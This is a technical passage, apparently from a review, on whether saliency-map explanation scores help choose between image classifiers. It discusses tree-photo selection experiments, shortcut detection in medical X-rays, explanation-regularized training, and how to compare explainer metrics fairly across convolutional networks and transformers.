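The networks had to tell whether a photograph contained a kahikatea, a conifer native to New Zealand. Experts had marked the pixels showing these trees. Jia and colleagues used 20% of their 534 photographs for training, 10% for validation and 70% for testing. They kept the validation set small because they expected explanations to help most when there are too few images to measure accuracy well.

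They trained each of seven networks for 50 passes and saved a version after every pass. From these 50 versions, they picked the one with the highest score on the validation photographs and measured its accuracy on the test photographs. They repeated this with ten random divisions of the photographs and tried 11 values of $\alpha$. The table gives the average test accuracy of the chosen versions:

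| Network | Accuracy alone ($\alpha = 1$) | Best $\alpha$ for that network | $\alpha = 0.7$ for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 81.18% | 82.06% | 82.06% |
| DenseNet | 82.42% | 83.24% | 83.24% |
| Inception-V3 | 82.20% | 82.50% | 82.50% |
| ResNet-18 | 82.72% | 83.08% | 82.99% |
| ResNet-50 | 83.43% | 83.68% | 83.49% |
| SqueezeNet | 82.01% | 82.01% | 81.43% |
| VGG-11 | 84.42% | 84.78% | 84.42% |

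With the best $\alpha$, six of the seven networks gained between 0.25 and 0.88 percentage points in accuracy. Choosing by accuracy alone worked best for SqueezeNet. Choosing by explanations alone lowered accuracy by 1.9 points on average, although it was the best rule for ResNet-18.

Jia and colleagues also tested whether the rule works without a mask for every validation photograph. With AlexNet, masks for 10% of the photographs were enough. The chosen versions reached 82.0% to 82.4%, depending on $\alpha$, compared with 81.2% when choosing by accuracy alone.

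### Weaknesses of the tree experiment

The gains with the best $\alpha$ overstate what a developer could expect. A developer has to set $\alpha$ before seeing any test results, but the best value is known only from Jia and colleagues' test results. Accuracy alone is also one of the 11 options, so the best option can never do worse than accuracy alone. If all seven networks use the same $\alpha$, the average gain is 0.18 to 0.27 points for values from 0.5 to 0.9, or roughly one more correct answer per run with about 374 test photographs. The published averages do not include a measure of how much the ten runs varied, so it is hard to rule out chance.

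The AlexNet results suggest that chance matters a lot here. Choosing only by the explanation score gave 82.3% with masks for about five validation photographs (10%), but 79.9% with masks for all 53. Five photographs should give a worse estimate of explanation quality than 53, so the rule should not have chosen better versions with fewer masks.

The small validation set also limits how well accuracy can distinguish between the 50 versions. With about 53 photographs, one more correct answer raises accuracy by 1.9 points, so many versions probably tied. The explanation score varies more finely and can break such ties, but so can the validation loss, which measures how much probability the network gives to the correct labels and requires no masks. The selection experiment did not include validation loss as an alternative.

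It is also unclear how closely the maps corresponded to the trees. In a separate comparison, Jia and colleagues trained the seven networks on 426 of the photographs. The networks' Guided Grad-CAM scores ranged from 0.517 to 0.615, and an uninformative map would score 0.5. AlexNet had the lowest score, although it gained the most from the selection rule.

The experiment's main limitation for the hospital choosing between classifiers A and B is that the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs. A version that relies on a shortcut could therefore also do well on the test, so the experiment can't show whether versions with better explanation scores are less likely to fail on photographs from other collections.

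### Correlations between accuracy and explanation quality

Jia and colleagues expected their rule to work because they had found that more accurate networks tend to have better explanations. They had compared the seven networks on the trees and on a collection of 11,788 bird photographs, using four explainers. All eight correlations were positive. However, with only seven networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level, and only one does. On the birds, the correlations also depend almost entirely on AlexNet, which had by far the lowest accuracy, at 49.5%. Recalculating them without AlexNet gives the following:

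| Explainer | Birds | Birds, without AlexNet | Trees | Trees, without AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.56 | −0.03 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Plain gradients | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.52 | −0.52 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Backpropagation (guided version) | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.67 |

The correlations on the trees hold up better, but the eight figures aren't independent evidence because they all come from the same seven designs.

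Jia and colleagues also compared the 50 saved versions of each network. The correlations between accuracy and localization ranged from 0.21 to 0.97 on the birds and from 0.36 to 0.80 on the trees. These are less informative than they look. Accuracy and localization both tend to improve during training, so they would correlate even if localization didn't help to choose between two late versions with the same accuracy.

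No one seems to have replicated the selection experiment. The closest study with a larger sample is *Cross-Model Consensus of Explanations and Beyond for Image Classification Models* (2021). It covers 81 models on everyday photographs and 85 on the same bird collection, and compares each model's explanations with a consensus of all the models' explanations. Models whose explanations were closer to the consensus tended to be more accurate, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.91.

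Those correlations are strong, but agreement with other models is different from agreement with an expert. If most models rely on the hospital's marker, the consensus map will highlight the marker, and a model that relies on the lungs will get a low score.

Accuracy and explanation quality are less closely correlated among models that differ only by chance. *Is Attention Interpretation?* (2022) trained each of its best configurations 100 times, on tasks in which a network classifies a set of items and its attention weights serve as the explanation. The correlation between validation accuracy and explanation quality was mild at best, and high accuracy did not reliably indicate good explanations. This result and the stronger ones can both hold if accuracy separates weak designs from strong ones but is a poor guide to explanation quality among near-identical models.

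### Can people choose the better model from its heatmaps?

A developer may also look at the maps directly instead of calculating a score. Inspecting explanations this way has worked with text. In the experiment with two text classifiers in *Why Should I Trust You?*, participants who saw explanations were good at identifying the one that did better on new data, although its test accuracy was lower (88.6% against 94.0%).

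In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) found no clear benefit with images. They trained one ResNet-18 to detect buses and trains, and another on wrong labels, so that it detected cars, vans and trucks instead. Participants with machine learning experience saw 32 example images with both networks' predictions. They then judged which network was more likely to be right about 12 further images, and which one a company should deploy at a station under different priorities.

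Without explanations, participants answered 67.8% of the questions correctly. The other groups saw maps either with the examples only or with the questions as well:

| Explanation | Maps with examples only | Maps with examples and questions |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad (averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Artificial maps that give away the answer | 72.2% | 75.6% |

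None of the six differences from the group without explanations was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The study was small, with margins of error of about 10 percentage points, so a useful effect is still possible. SmoothGrad had both the best and the worst result, which is hard to explain except by chance or by participants misreading the maps.

Im and colleagues designed the artificial maps to reveal the right answer through simple patterns, but participants still interpreted them in very different ways. The maps did help people describe the networks: 41.7% of those who saw them mentioned that one network gave false alarms for cars, compared with 16.7% of those without explanations. But noticing the fault did not lead to significantly better choices.

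### Finding shortcuts nobody suspected

Explanations would be especially valuable if they revealed a shortcut that no one had thought to test for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined whether they do, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class, so a network could learn to recognize the class by that mark.

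They checked that the network relied on the shortcut by adding the mark to images it had assigned to other classes. They counted it as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% of the predictions switched to the marked class. For a network to count as sound, fewer than 10% could switch for each of the three marks.

They then compared saliency maps using a measure of visual similarity, where 1 means that two maps are identical. These are the results for the hand X-rays with the hospital tag:

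| Maps compared | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on tagged X-rays, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network on tagged X-rays, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut network and sound network on untagged X-rays | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlight a visible tag when the network relies on it (first row), but they also highlight it when the network ignores it (second row), which is a serious false-alarm problem. Someone comparing two networks might still choose correctly here, since the shortcut network's maps match the tag more closely with all four explainers. On the dog photographs, however, the sound network's plain-gradient maps matched the tag better than the shortcut network's, at 0.76 against 0.71.

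The third row concerns a developer who has no images with the tag. The maps can't highlight a tag that isn't there, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert anyone to the problem. The two networks' maps differ, except with Guided Backpropagation, but sound networks can also have different maps, so a difference alone doesn't indicate a problem. With the blurred background, all four methods performed poorly even when the researchers knew what to look for.

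In the second part of the study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a model before. Among participants who had not been warned about shortcuts, the median rating of the shortcut network was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods made these participants clearly reject the network.

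Choosing between two models only requires ranking them correctly. The unwarned participants with SmoothGrad maps did so, giving the sound network a median rating of 4, and warned participants with the same maps gave the same two medians. Without explanations, neither the warned nor the unwarned participants rated the sound network higher. However, only the warned participants who used TCAV clearly rejected the shortcut network, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how much an output depends on a concept that the user has specified, so it helps to confirm a suspicion but can't find a shortcut nobody has thought of.

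*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) measures how much information explanations contain about whether a network relies on an artifact. The explanations often contained a substantial amount, but in a form that people often could not perceive. A program that compares heatmaps from many networks might therefore detect a shortcut that a person looking at them would miss.

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) got more encouraging results with other explainers in *Right for the Wrong Reason*. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted dark area to between 0% and 100% of the positive X-rays in both the training and test sets. As this percentage rose, the networks' ROC AUC rose too, almost reaching 1. A developer looking only at that score would have preferred the networks trained on the most contaminated data.

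To measure whether a map revealed the mark, they counted how many of its pixels were in the top 10% of the map. With $C$ for the set of pixels that the mark covers,

$$\text{confounder sensitivity} = \frac{|\,\mathrm{Top}_{10\%} \cap C\,|}{|C|}$$

They used only X-rays for which adding the mark changed the prediction. A random map would score about 0.10. The metric doesn't penalize a map for highlighting other areas, since the network may be using those too.

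SHAP, which hides parts of an image in different combinations and credits each part with its effect on the output, was the best explainer for an ordinary network. It did extremely well on the hospital tag but had trouble with the vertical lines. Guided Backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the network relied on the mark. Attri-Net, a network that first draws a map for each disease and then bases its prediction on that map, gave the most balanced results. To use it, a developer has to replace the model, not just the explainer. In these experiments, Attri-Net classified about as well as a ResNet-50.

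Sun and colleagues knew where the marks were and didn't test whether people would notice them in the maps. Their results support using SHAP to check for a visible shortcut, but don't show that a hospital would discover an unexpected one. DeGrave and colleagues found the side markers by looking at saliency maps, but only after poor results on outside X-rays had made them suspicious.

More recent work tries to rely less on someone noticing a pattern when searching for shortcuts. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) builds on Reveal2Revise, a framework for finding and correcting shortcuts. It adds semi-automated steps because experts would otherwise have to label many images.

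### External images and edited images

Adebayo et al. and Sun et al. both used edited images to find out which networks relied on a shortcut, then tested whether the maps showed that reliance. A hospital can test its own classifiers with the same kind of edited images without drawing any maps, but knowing what to edit is difficult.

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) describes one such test, based on expert masks, for models that answer questions about X-rays. In each of its 452 cases, a radiologist has drawn a box around the finding. A program blacks out the box and records how often a correct "yes" changes. It then blacks out a same-sized rectangle elsewhere, either in a far corner or at the mirror-image position on the other side of the chest, and records how often a correct answer stays the same.

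A model that relies on the marked finding should change its answer in the first case and keep it in the second. If its answer stays the same in both, it may not depend on that part of the image. If its answer changes in both, it may be reacting to the black rectangle, as the network did with the black patch on the aerial photograph. The mirrored rectangle is the better control because it usually covers similar anatomy, although some diseases affect both lungs.

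This test needs the same expert markings as a localization score, but no explainer. A hospital that has already paid for the markings can use them to test its classifiers directly, instead of only comparing the markings with heatmaps. The result must still be interpreted carefully, because a model's answer can stay the same if there is enough evidence of the disease outside the marked area.

*Mask of truth* (2024) trains and tests networks on chest X-rays with the lungs removed, or with only the lungs left in, and does the same with the optic disc in photographs of the retina. If a network trained on complete X-rays still detects pneumonia when the lungs are removed, it must be using something else. If a network trained on X-rays without lungs can detect pneumonia, the images contain other cues, but this doesn't show that the hospital's classifier uses them.

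Testing on external images finds different faults. It shows that a model fails at a new hospital even when nobody can guess the cause, or when the cause, such as image sharpness, isn't confined to one part of the image. For the two elbow models in the second section, X-rays of 120 outside patients were enough to show which was better. But external images can miss a shortcut that also works at the new hospital, and they don't show why a model failed. Edited images can test a specific cause at the original hospital, but only if someone has thought of it.

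Viviano and colleagues tested whether localization scores could replace external images when a developer has none. They built two tasks from public medical images. In one, the disease was correlated with the hospital, and in the other with the direction from which the X-ray was taken. They changed these correlations between the training and test images and trained versions of ResNet-18, some with methods meant to reduce the network's reliance on anything outside an expert's mask.

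Viviano and colleagues measured localization by taking as many top pixels as the mask contains, then dividing the overlap between those pixels and the mask by their combined area. Networks with better localization usually generalized better on the artificial images with crosses, but there was no strong relationship on the medical images. The researchers suggest that the cause of poor generalization may not always be in a particular place in the image. Their study is more relevant to the hospital than the tree experiment is, because its test images differed from the training images in the way that makes shortcuts fail.

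### Training a model toward the explanation score

A developer can also train a model to have better explanations instead of choosing among finished models. In experiments by Viviano and colleagues, training with masks improved performance when the test images differed from the training images. But the size of this improvement didn't correspond closely to how much the saliency maps improved, so masks may help for reasons that a localization score doesn't measure.

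*From Attribution to Action* (2025) also reports mostly positive results for ALIGN, a method that trains a network's predictions and explanations together. Each network learned from one of two collections of photographs and then classified photographs from other collections. ALIGN was more accurate than ordinary training in five of the six tests, by 1.0 to 6.6 percentage points. In the sixth, its accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 59.4% for ordinary training.

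A model with better maps can also be less accurate. Nguyen, Oberföll and Färber (2020), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, replaced the backgrounds of training photographs with random pixels, so that a VGG-16 network could only learn from the objects. Compared with a network trained on the original photographs, this network had Grad-CAM maps with more of their value on the object, but it was less accurate. Nguyen and colleagues argue that such a network could be preferable where the usual background is missing, but they didn't test it on such photographs.

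In another of their experiments, further training of the later layers improved the maps while accuracy stayed the same. A developer watching only accuracy would have stopped earlier. Whether the extra training made the network more reliable is again unknown.

The clearest warning against treating better localization as better explanation comes from a study of brain MRI scans. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained ResNet-50 networks to distinguish three types of tumor on 3,064 images from 233 patients. They compared ordinary training with a method that rewards consistent Grad-CAM maps. If a program flips or crops a scan, the new map should look like the old map after the same flip or crop. With $\Phi(x)$ for the map of scan $x$, $T_i$ for the change made to scan $i$, and sim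 for the similarity of two maps, the penalty for one scan is

$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(\Phi(x_i)),\, \Phi(T_i(x_i)))/0.5\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(\Phi(x_i)),\, \Phi(T_j(x_j)))/0.5\big)}$$

The penalty is small if the altered map of a scan is more similar to the map of the altered scan than to the maps of other scans. Training minimizes this penalty together with the usual classification error. It uses no tumor masks, so it doesn't directly optimize the localization score.

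Akter and colleagues divided the patients into five groups and tested on each in turn. The averages were as follows:

| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Pointing game | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion area (high is good) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion area (low is good) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| IROF (high is good) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

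Both localization metrics improved for all three tumor types. Among the faithfulness metrics, insertion improved overall, deletion got worse and IROF stayed the same. But for meningiomas, insertion fell and IROF rose, while the opposite happened for gliomas.

The insertion and deletion areas both rose by 0.05, so the gap between them stayed at 0.37. This may be because the new network gave higher probabilities to partly altered images in general, whichever pixels the map ranked first. IROF, which divides by the network's initial confidence, did not change. The differences are also no larger than the variation between the five groups of patients, so the apparent worsening on deletion is as uncertain as the improvement on insertion.

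The study used one dataset, one explainer and one random seed. Earlier research had shown that the tumor types in this dataset can be told apart without looking at the tumor, partly from which slice of the brain the image shows. For pituitary tumors, accuracy was above 94% with both kinds of training, but the map's highest pixel fell inside the tumor less than 13% of the time. The networks may have been using something other than the tumor. If so, a map that moved into the tumor without a matching change in the network would be a worse explanation, despite its better localization score.

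Similar training now exists for models that reason in words about images. In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL with rewards for correct answers, for following the required format, and for the share of the saliency map that falls inside a box marked by people. They report better task performance and more faithful reasoning. But they treat agreement with the box as a sign of faithfulness, which Akter and colleagues warn against. Gong and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose their saliency method partly for speed and that it may not be the most faithful one available.

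Developers can even make a model's maps look favourable without changing its predictions. A hospital comparing A and B should therefore ask whether either vendor used explanation scores during training. If so, it should test both classifiers on something the training did not reward, such as whether the output changes when a program edits the image to replace the diseased part of the lung with healthy tissue.

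## Can explanation scores be compared fairly between models?

Suppose a hospital runs the same explainer and the same metric on the same X-rays, and classifier A gets a higher explanation score than classifier B. Nothing has changed except the classifier, so the difference seems to come from the classifiers. But an explainer can suit one model better than another. Write $s_{m,e}$ for the score of model $m$ with explainer $e$. It contains a part $a_m$ due to the model, a part $b_e$ due to the explainer, and a part $c_{m,e}$ due to how well the two fit together. The difference between the models is then

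$$s_{A,e} - s_{B,e} = (a_A - a_B) + (c_{A,e} - c_{B,e})$$

Using one explainer for both models removes $b_e$ but leaves the fit, and the hospital only wants to know the first bracket.

How well an explainer fits a model can affect the score more than the difference between the models does. In Cedro and Chlebus's results, described in the first section, the ResNet-34 led the pretrained ResNet-50 by 0.034 to 0.055 with four explainers but trailed it by 0.047 with Grad-CAM. Its average lead over all five was 0.024, and the Grad-CAM result was 0.071 below that average. The effect of fit may be larger when comparing convolutional networks with transformers, because their designs differ much more than those of the two ResNets.

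### One explainer, different architectures

Transformers have no final convolutional layer for Grad-CAM to use, and taking their last layer instead doesn't work. A standard Vision Transformer predicts from a single summary vector, which collects information from the image patches in a series of attention layers. After the last of these layers, the patches can no longer affect the prediction, so their gradients there are zero and a Grad-CAM map drawn from them is blank for every label. The analyst has to pick an earlier layer, and each one gives a different map.

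The models' grids also differ in resolution. ViT-B/16 divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into 196 patches, whereas the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 has only 49 cells. A finer grid can follow a small mask more closely, so the transformer could get a better localization score even if it relies on the lesion no more than the ResNet does.

Published findings on Grad-CAM for transformers conflict. Stassin, Corduant and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability and Evaluation of Vision Transformers*, found that Grad-CAM's maps for ViT-B/16 stayed the same when they changed the label to be explained. But Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues ranked Grad-CAM first of 11 explainers on a similar transformer in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, from the 2026 XAI4CV workshop on explainable computer vision. The two studies used different metrics and images, and they may also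 have adapted Grad-CAM differently.

Other explainers have the same problem. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, passes the output back through the network and divides it among the neurons by fixed rules. For their 2024 benchmark LATEC, described in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues had to use different LRP rules for transformers than for convolutional networks. The rankings of LRP, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM's relatives all differed a lot between the two types of network. Klein and colleagues suggest averaging Grad-CAM over several layers, although this can blur the map.

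The stability of Occlusion's maps also depended on the model, although the method seems more neutral because it needs nothing from inside the network. It covers one square of the image at a time and records how far the output falls. Kowsar and colleagues measured how much the maps changed when they altered the images slightly, and reported 0 for ResNet-50, 0.467 for the transformer ViT-Base and 0.494 for CLIP, a network that learned to match images with text. They attribute the zero to Occlusion's fixed sliding window, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the window was also fixed for the other two models.

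### Unfamiliar images

Occlusion and the deletion area both rely on blanking out parts of an image. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) explains why this affects architectures differently. A convolutional network slides its filters over the whole image, so every missing pixel needs a replacement value, and that value affects the network's output. A transformer works on a set of patches and can leave some out. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) also describes transformers as better suited to tests that remove parts of an image.

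Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, an earlier study than the comparison of 326 models, provide figures that show how much the blanks matter. They divided photographs into patches and blanked out the one patch in each photograph whose loss hurt the network most. They then trained each network further on photographs, half of which had one random patch blanked out, and repeated the test. The falls in accuracy below are in percentage points:

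| Network | Accuracy on whole photographs | Fall with one patch blanked | Same fall after the further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 38.9 | 27.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 34.2 | 23.0 |
| VGG-16 | 71.6% | 35.2 | 25.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.4% | 23.5 | 18.2 |

Further training on images with blank squares reduced the fall by 11 points for ResNet-50 and by 5 for ViT-B/16. Some of this reduction may have come from the networks learning to use other parts of the photograph, rather than from familiarity with the blanks. But the blanks clearly disrupted the original ResNet-50 more than the original ViT-B/16. On a deletion test, that alone would make ResNet-50's output drop sooner and its maps look more faithful.

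The shape of the deleted area also affects the deletion score. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) shows that deleting pixels lowers the output both by removing information and by leaving isolated pixels in an unnatural pattern. A speckled map deletes scattered pixels, while a smooth one deletes a connected region. A model with noisier maps than another could therefore get a better deletion score because the scattered deletions disrupt its output.

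### Starting confidence

As the third section explained, a less confident model can get a better (lower) deletion area without having better maps. For example, if one model outputs 0.9, 0.45 and 0 with none, half and all of the image deleted, and another outputs 0.6, 0.3 and 0, their deletion areas are 0.45 and 0.30. Dividing each area by the model's output on the intact image gives 0.50 for both.

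Division doesn't always help. Developers often recalibrate a finished classifier by dividing its raw scores by a constant, so that its probabilities better match how often it is right. This changes none of its yes-or-no answers at the usual threshold of 0.5. In a yes-or-no task, a raw score $z$ becomes the probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose the raw scores at the three stages are 4, 0 and −4, and recalibration halves them to 2, 0 and −2:

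| Version of the same model | 0% deleted | 50% deleted | 100% deleted | Area | Area divided by starting value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Recalibrated | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

Here the areas were equal before division, and dividing them creates a difference between two versions of the same network. Real outputs also don't always reach zero. In the aerial photograph from Klotz and colleagues, the network still gave "agricultural land" a probability of 0.38 with most of the image blacked out.

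Some researchers have scored explanations only for the 250 images that a model classifies correctly with the most confidence. Hesse and colleagues object that such images may not be typical. The set of 250 images would also usually differ between two models.

Their own solution uses ranks. They blank out one patch at a time, usually from a grid of 16, and record how far the raw score for the label drops. They also add up the map's values in each patch. Their "in-domain single-deletion score" is the Spearman correlation between these two lists, averaged over all images. Halving the raw scores would halve every drop without changing the order, so recalibration can't affect the result. The further training described above makes the blank patches familiar to the model.

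The best general-purpose explainer reached a correlation of only 0.25 on ResNet-50. The score fell as ResNets got deeper, from 18 to 152 layers. It was higher for VGG-16 than for ResNet-50, and lowest for ViT-B/16. Network size therefore seems to matter more for this measure of faithfulness than for Cedro and Chlebus's localization scores. Explainers ranked nearly the same across training seeds, with correlations of at least 0.996.

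This is probably the best existing way to compare faithfulness between architectures, but like other faithfulness metrics, it doesn't test whether the model relies on the right evidence. B-cos networks scored far above an ordinary ResNet-50, but the later study of 326 models found that B-cos networks relied more on the background. A hospital that chose by this score could end up with a model that relies on the wrong evidence, even if its explanations make this easy to see.

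The method also scores a slightly different network from the one the hospital would deploy. The further training took about seven hours for a ResNet-50 and changed its probability for the correct label by 0.049 on average. For comparison, the original ResNet-50 and VGG-16 differed by 0.133. If a vendor keeps its weights secret, the hospital can't do the further training.

### Four ways to delete part of a breast scan

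In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested how much the replacement for deleted patches matters in medical imaging. They used one model, which classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. A pretrained DINOv3 transformer processes each slice of the scan, and a second transformer combines the slices. The model's accuracy on 116 test scans was only 57%, although it was better at detecting malignant cases, with a ROC AUC of 0.81.

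They compared four ways of deleting patches. Black and white masking used values beyond anything in the test scans, at 10 standard deviations below and above the average. Another method filled each patch with the darkest value in the same scan. Attention masking blocked the patch inside the transformer's attention layers, so that it played no part in the computation. These are the deletion areas, where low values are good:

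| Order of deletion | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM (attention weighted by gradients) | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM (Grad-CAM without the averaging) | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

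Grad-CAM beat a random order by 0.008 with black masking and by 0.176 with attention masking. The black patches seem to have disrupted the model's predictions whichever patches the program deleted first. All the areas in the black column are close to one third, which is the average over the classes that a three-class model would get if it gave the same probabilities to every scan.

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of explainers depends strongly on the replacement. Their deletion areas support a weaker claim. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM were the best two with all four methods, and they only swapped places or tied, by margins well within the reported uncertainty. The gap between good and bad maps changed far more than the order. (There is one possible exception. The study gives two different values for an explainer called GMAR with attention masking, 0.412 and about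 0.445. If the larger is correct, GMAR drops behind HiResCAM, which it beats with the other three methods.)

The random row matters more for comparing models. A random order scored 0.355 with black masking, almost as good as the best map with attention masking. If a hospital tested a convolutional network with black masking and a transformer with attention masking, it could mistake worthless maps from the convolutional network for good ones.

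Poolpol and colleagues recommend attention masking for transformers because it removes a patch without adding an artificial one. This is sound advice for comparing two transformers, but it doesn't help compare a transformer with a convolutional network, which has no attention layers to mask. Using black patches for both would disturb the two models to different degrees, and using a different method for each would make the areas hard to compare.

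They also recommend separating label-specific maps, such as Grad-CAM's, from maps that are the same for every label, such as attention rollout's. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three labels, its deletion area with attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than attention rollout's 0.413. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore came from its maps being label-specific. A developer who used Grad-CAM for a convolutional network and attention rollout for a transformer would give the convolutional network that advantage.

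### How far metrics and explainers disagree

LATEC gives some idea of how much the choice of metric matters. Klein and colleagues tested 17 explainers with 20 metrics on several kinds of data, including photographs, eye scans and three-dimensional scans, in 7,560 combinations. For each explainer, they checked whether metrics meant to measure the same property agreed on its rank more closely than random rankings would.

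On images, the metrics passed this test in about half the cases. The share was only about 27% for Occlusion and three other explainers, but 89% for Kernel SHAP, mostly because it consistently scored badly. With so few metrics for each property, the test can miss real agreement, so a failure doesn't mean the ranks were random. But some conflicts are large. Among the 17 explainers, Grad-CAM came third by IROF and twelfth by deletion area. A version of LRP for attention layers came first by three faithfulness metrics and last by another.

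Stassin and colleagues ran a smaller study and found even less agreement. They scored explanations of 2,000 photographs with 14 metrics, all for ViT-B/16. Only two metrics ranked the explainers alike, and their formulas are almost the same. Both measure how much a map changes when the image changes slightly, but one takes the average change and the other takes the largest.

Stassin and colleagues also counted how often a metric favoured the same explainer from one photograph to the next. When comparing one pair of explainers, sparseness favoured the same one in 98% of the photographs. For another pair, a faithfulness metric did so in only 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The second pair were two versions of one method, so a near tie is not surprising, but they found that faithfulness metrics in general separated explainers less clearly than other metrics did. An average over 2,000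 photographs can hide this inconsistency, as can a hospital's average over all its X-rays.

Kowsar and colleagues examined whether the ranking of explainers carries over from one model to another. They scored 11 explainers on six metrics, using ResNet-50, ViT-Base and CLIP on ImageNet photographs and ten sets of medical images. The table gives each explainer's published place, followed by its average rank over the 11 sets of images, calculated from the published averages for each type of image. An explainer ranked at random would average 6.

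| Explainer | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 1st (4.6) | 11th (6.9) | 7th (6.0) |
| Plain gradients | 2nd (4.9) | 7th (5.8) | 6th (5.5) |
| Occlusion | 3rd (5.2) | 5th (5.3) | 1st (4.4) |
| Grad-CAM | 4th (5.4) | 1st (3.5) | 2nd (4.8) |

The places exaggerate some differences between explainers. On ResNet-50, the average ranks of the first and fourth explainers differ by less than one. The published places for ViT-Base also skip some numbers, and they list SmoothGrad as eleventh although it is tenth by average rank. Even so, SmoothGrad's average rank is substantially worse on ViT-Base (6.9) than on ResNet-50 (4.6). A developer who compared the two models using only SmoothGrad would probably be favouring ResNet-50.

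ViT-Base and CLIP share the same transformer design, yet the explainers rank differently on them. Kowsar and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, since ViT-Base was trained to predict labels and CLIP to match images with text. The two were also trained on different images, so the objective may not be the only cause. An explainer can therefore suit one model better than another, even when both have the same architecture.

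The type of image also affects how explainers rank. Grad-CAM had an average rank of 2.67 for ResNet-50 on the ImageNet photographs and 7.78 on the CT images. A hospital therefore can't choose an explainer for CT images based on how well it did on photographs.

LATEC's findings are more reassuring. Rankings of explainers mostly carried over between architectures, except for LRP and the Grad-CAM family. This conflicts with the newer benchmark, but the two agree on Grad-CAM and can't be compared directly on SmoothGrad, which LATEC left out of its main rankings. LATEC also combined many more metrics, which reduces the influence of any one metric's quirks. The newer results are a good reason to test several explainers on the hospital's own models, but they don't show that every explainer behaves erratically.

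### What a fair comparison needs

For a fair comparison, both models must explain the same images. Kowsar and colleagues, like several others, score only images that the model classified correctly, so two models that make different mistakes are scored on different images. Keeping only the images that both classified correctly solves this, but it discards the errors, which are the cases where a hospital most needs to know what the model relied on. It is better to score all of the images and report separate results for those that both models classified correctly.

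The maps should also explain the same label. If A answers "pneumonia" and B answers "healthy", maps for their own answers explain different labels. The hospital can avoid this by generating both maps for pneumonia. It also has to bring the maps to the same resolution, and it should check whether a coarser grid can match the smallest masks.

Several explainers are necessary because no single one suits every model, and they should work in different ways. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP are closely related, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among one of them, Grad-CAM and Occlusion. Counting the three related methods as one explainer lowers the ResNet-34's average lead over the ResNet-50 from 0.024 to 0.015. If the higher-scoring model changes from one explainer to another, the scores don't support choosing either.

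The hospital should choose the explainers, metrics and replacement values before it sees any scores. Five explainers, six metrics and four replacement values allow up to 120 comparisons, and someone who wants A to win will probably find one that favors it.

Each score needs to be compared with its own chance level. For localization, that level depends on the size of the mask and on whether the map has negative values. For deletion, the hospital can delete patches from the same images in a random order, separately for each model, and report how much the map's order improves on the random one. The random patches must have the same size and shape as those deleted in the map's order, since scattered pixels disturb a network differently. Even with this correction, Grad-CAM's improvement over a random order on the breast scans ranged from 0.008 to 0.176, depending on what replaced the deleted patches.

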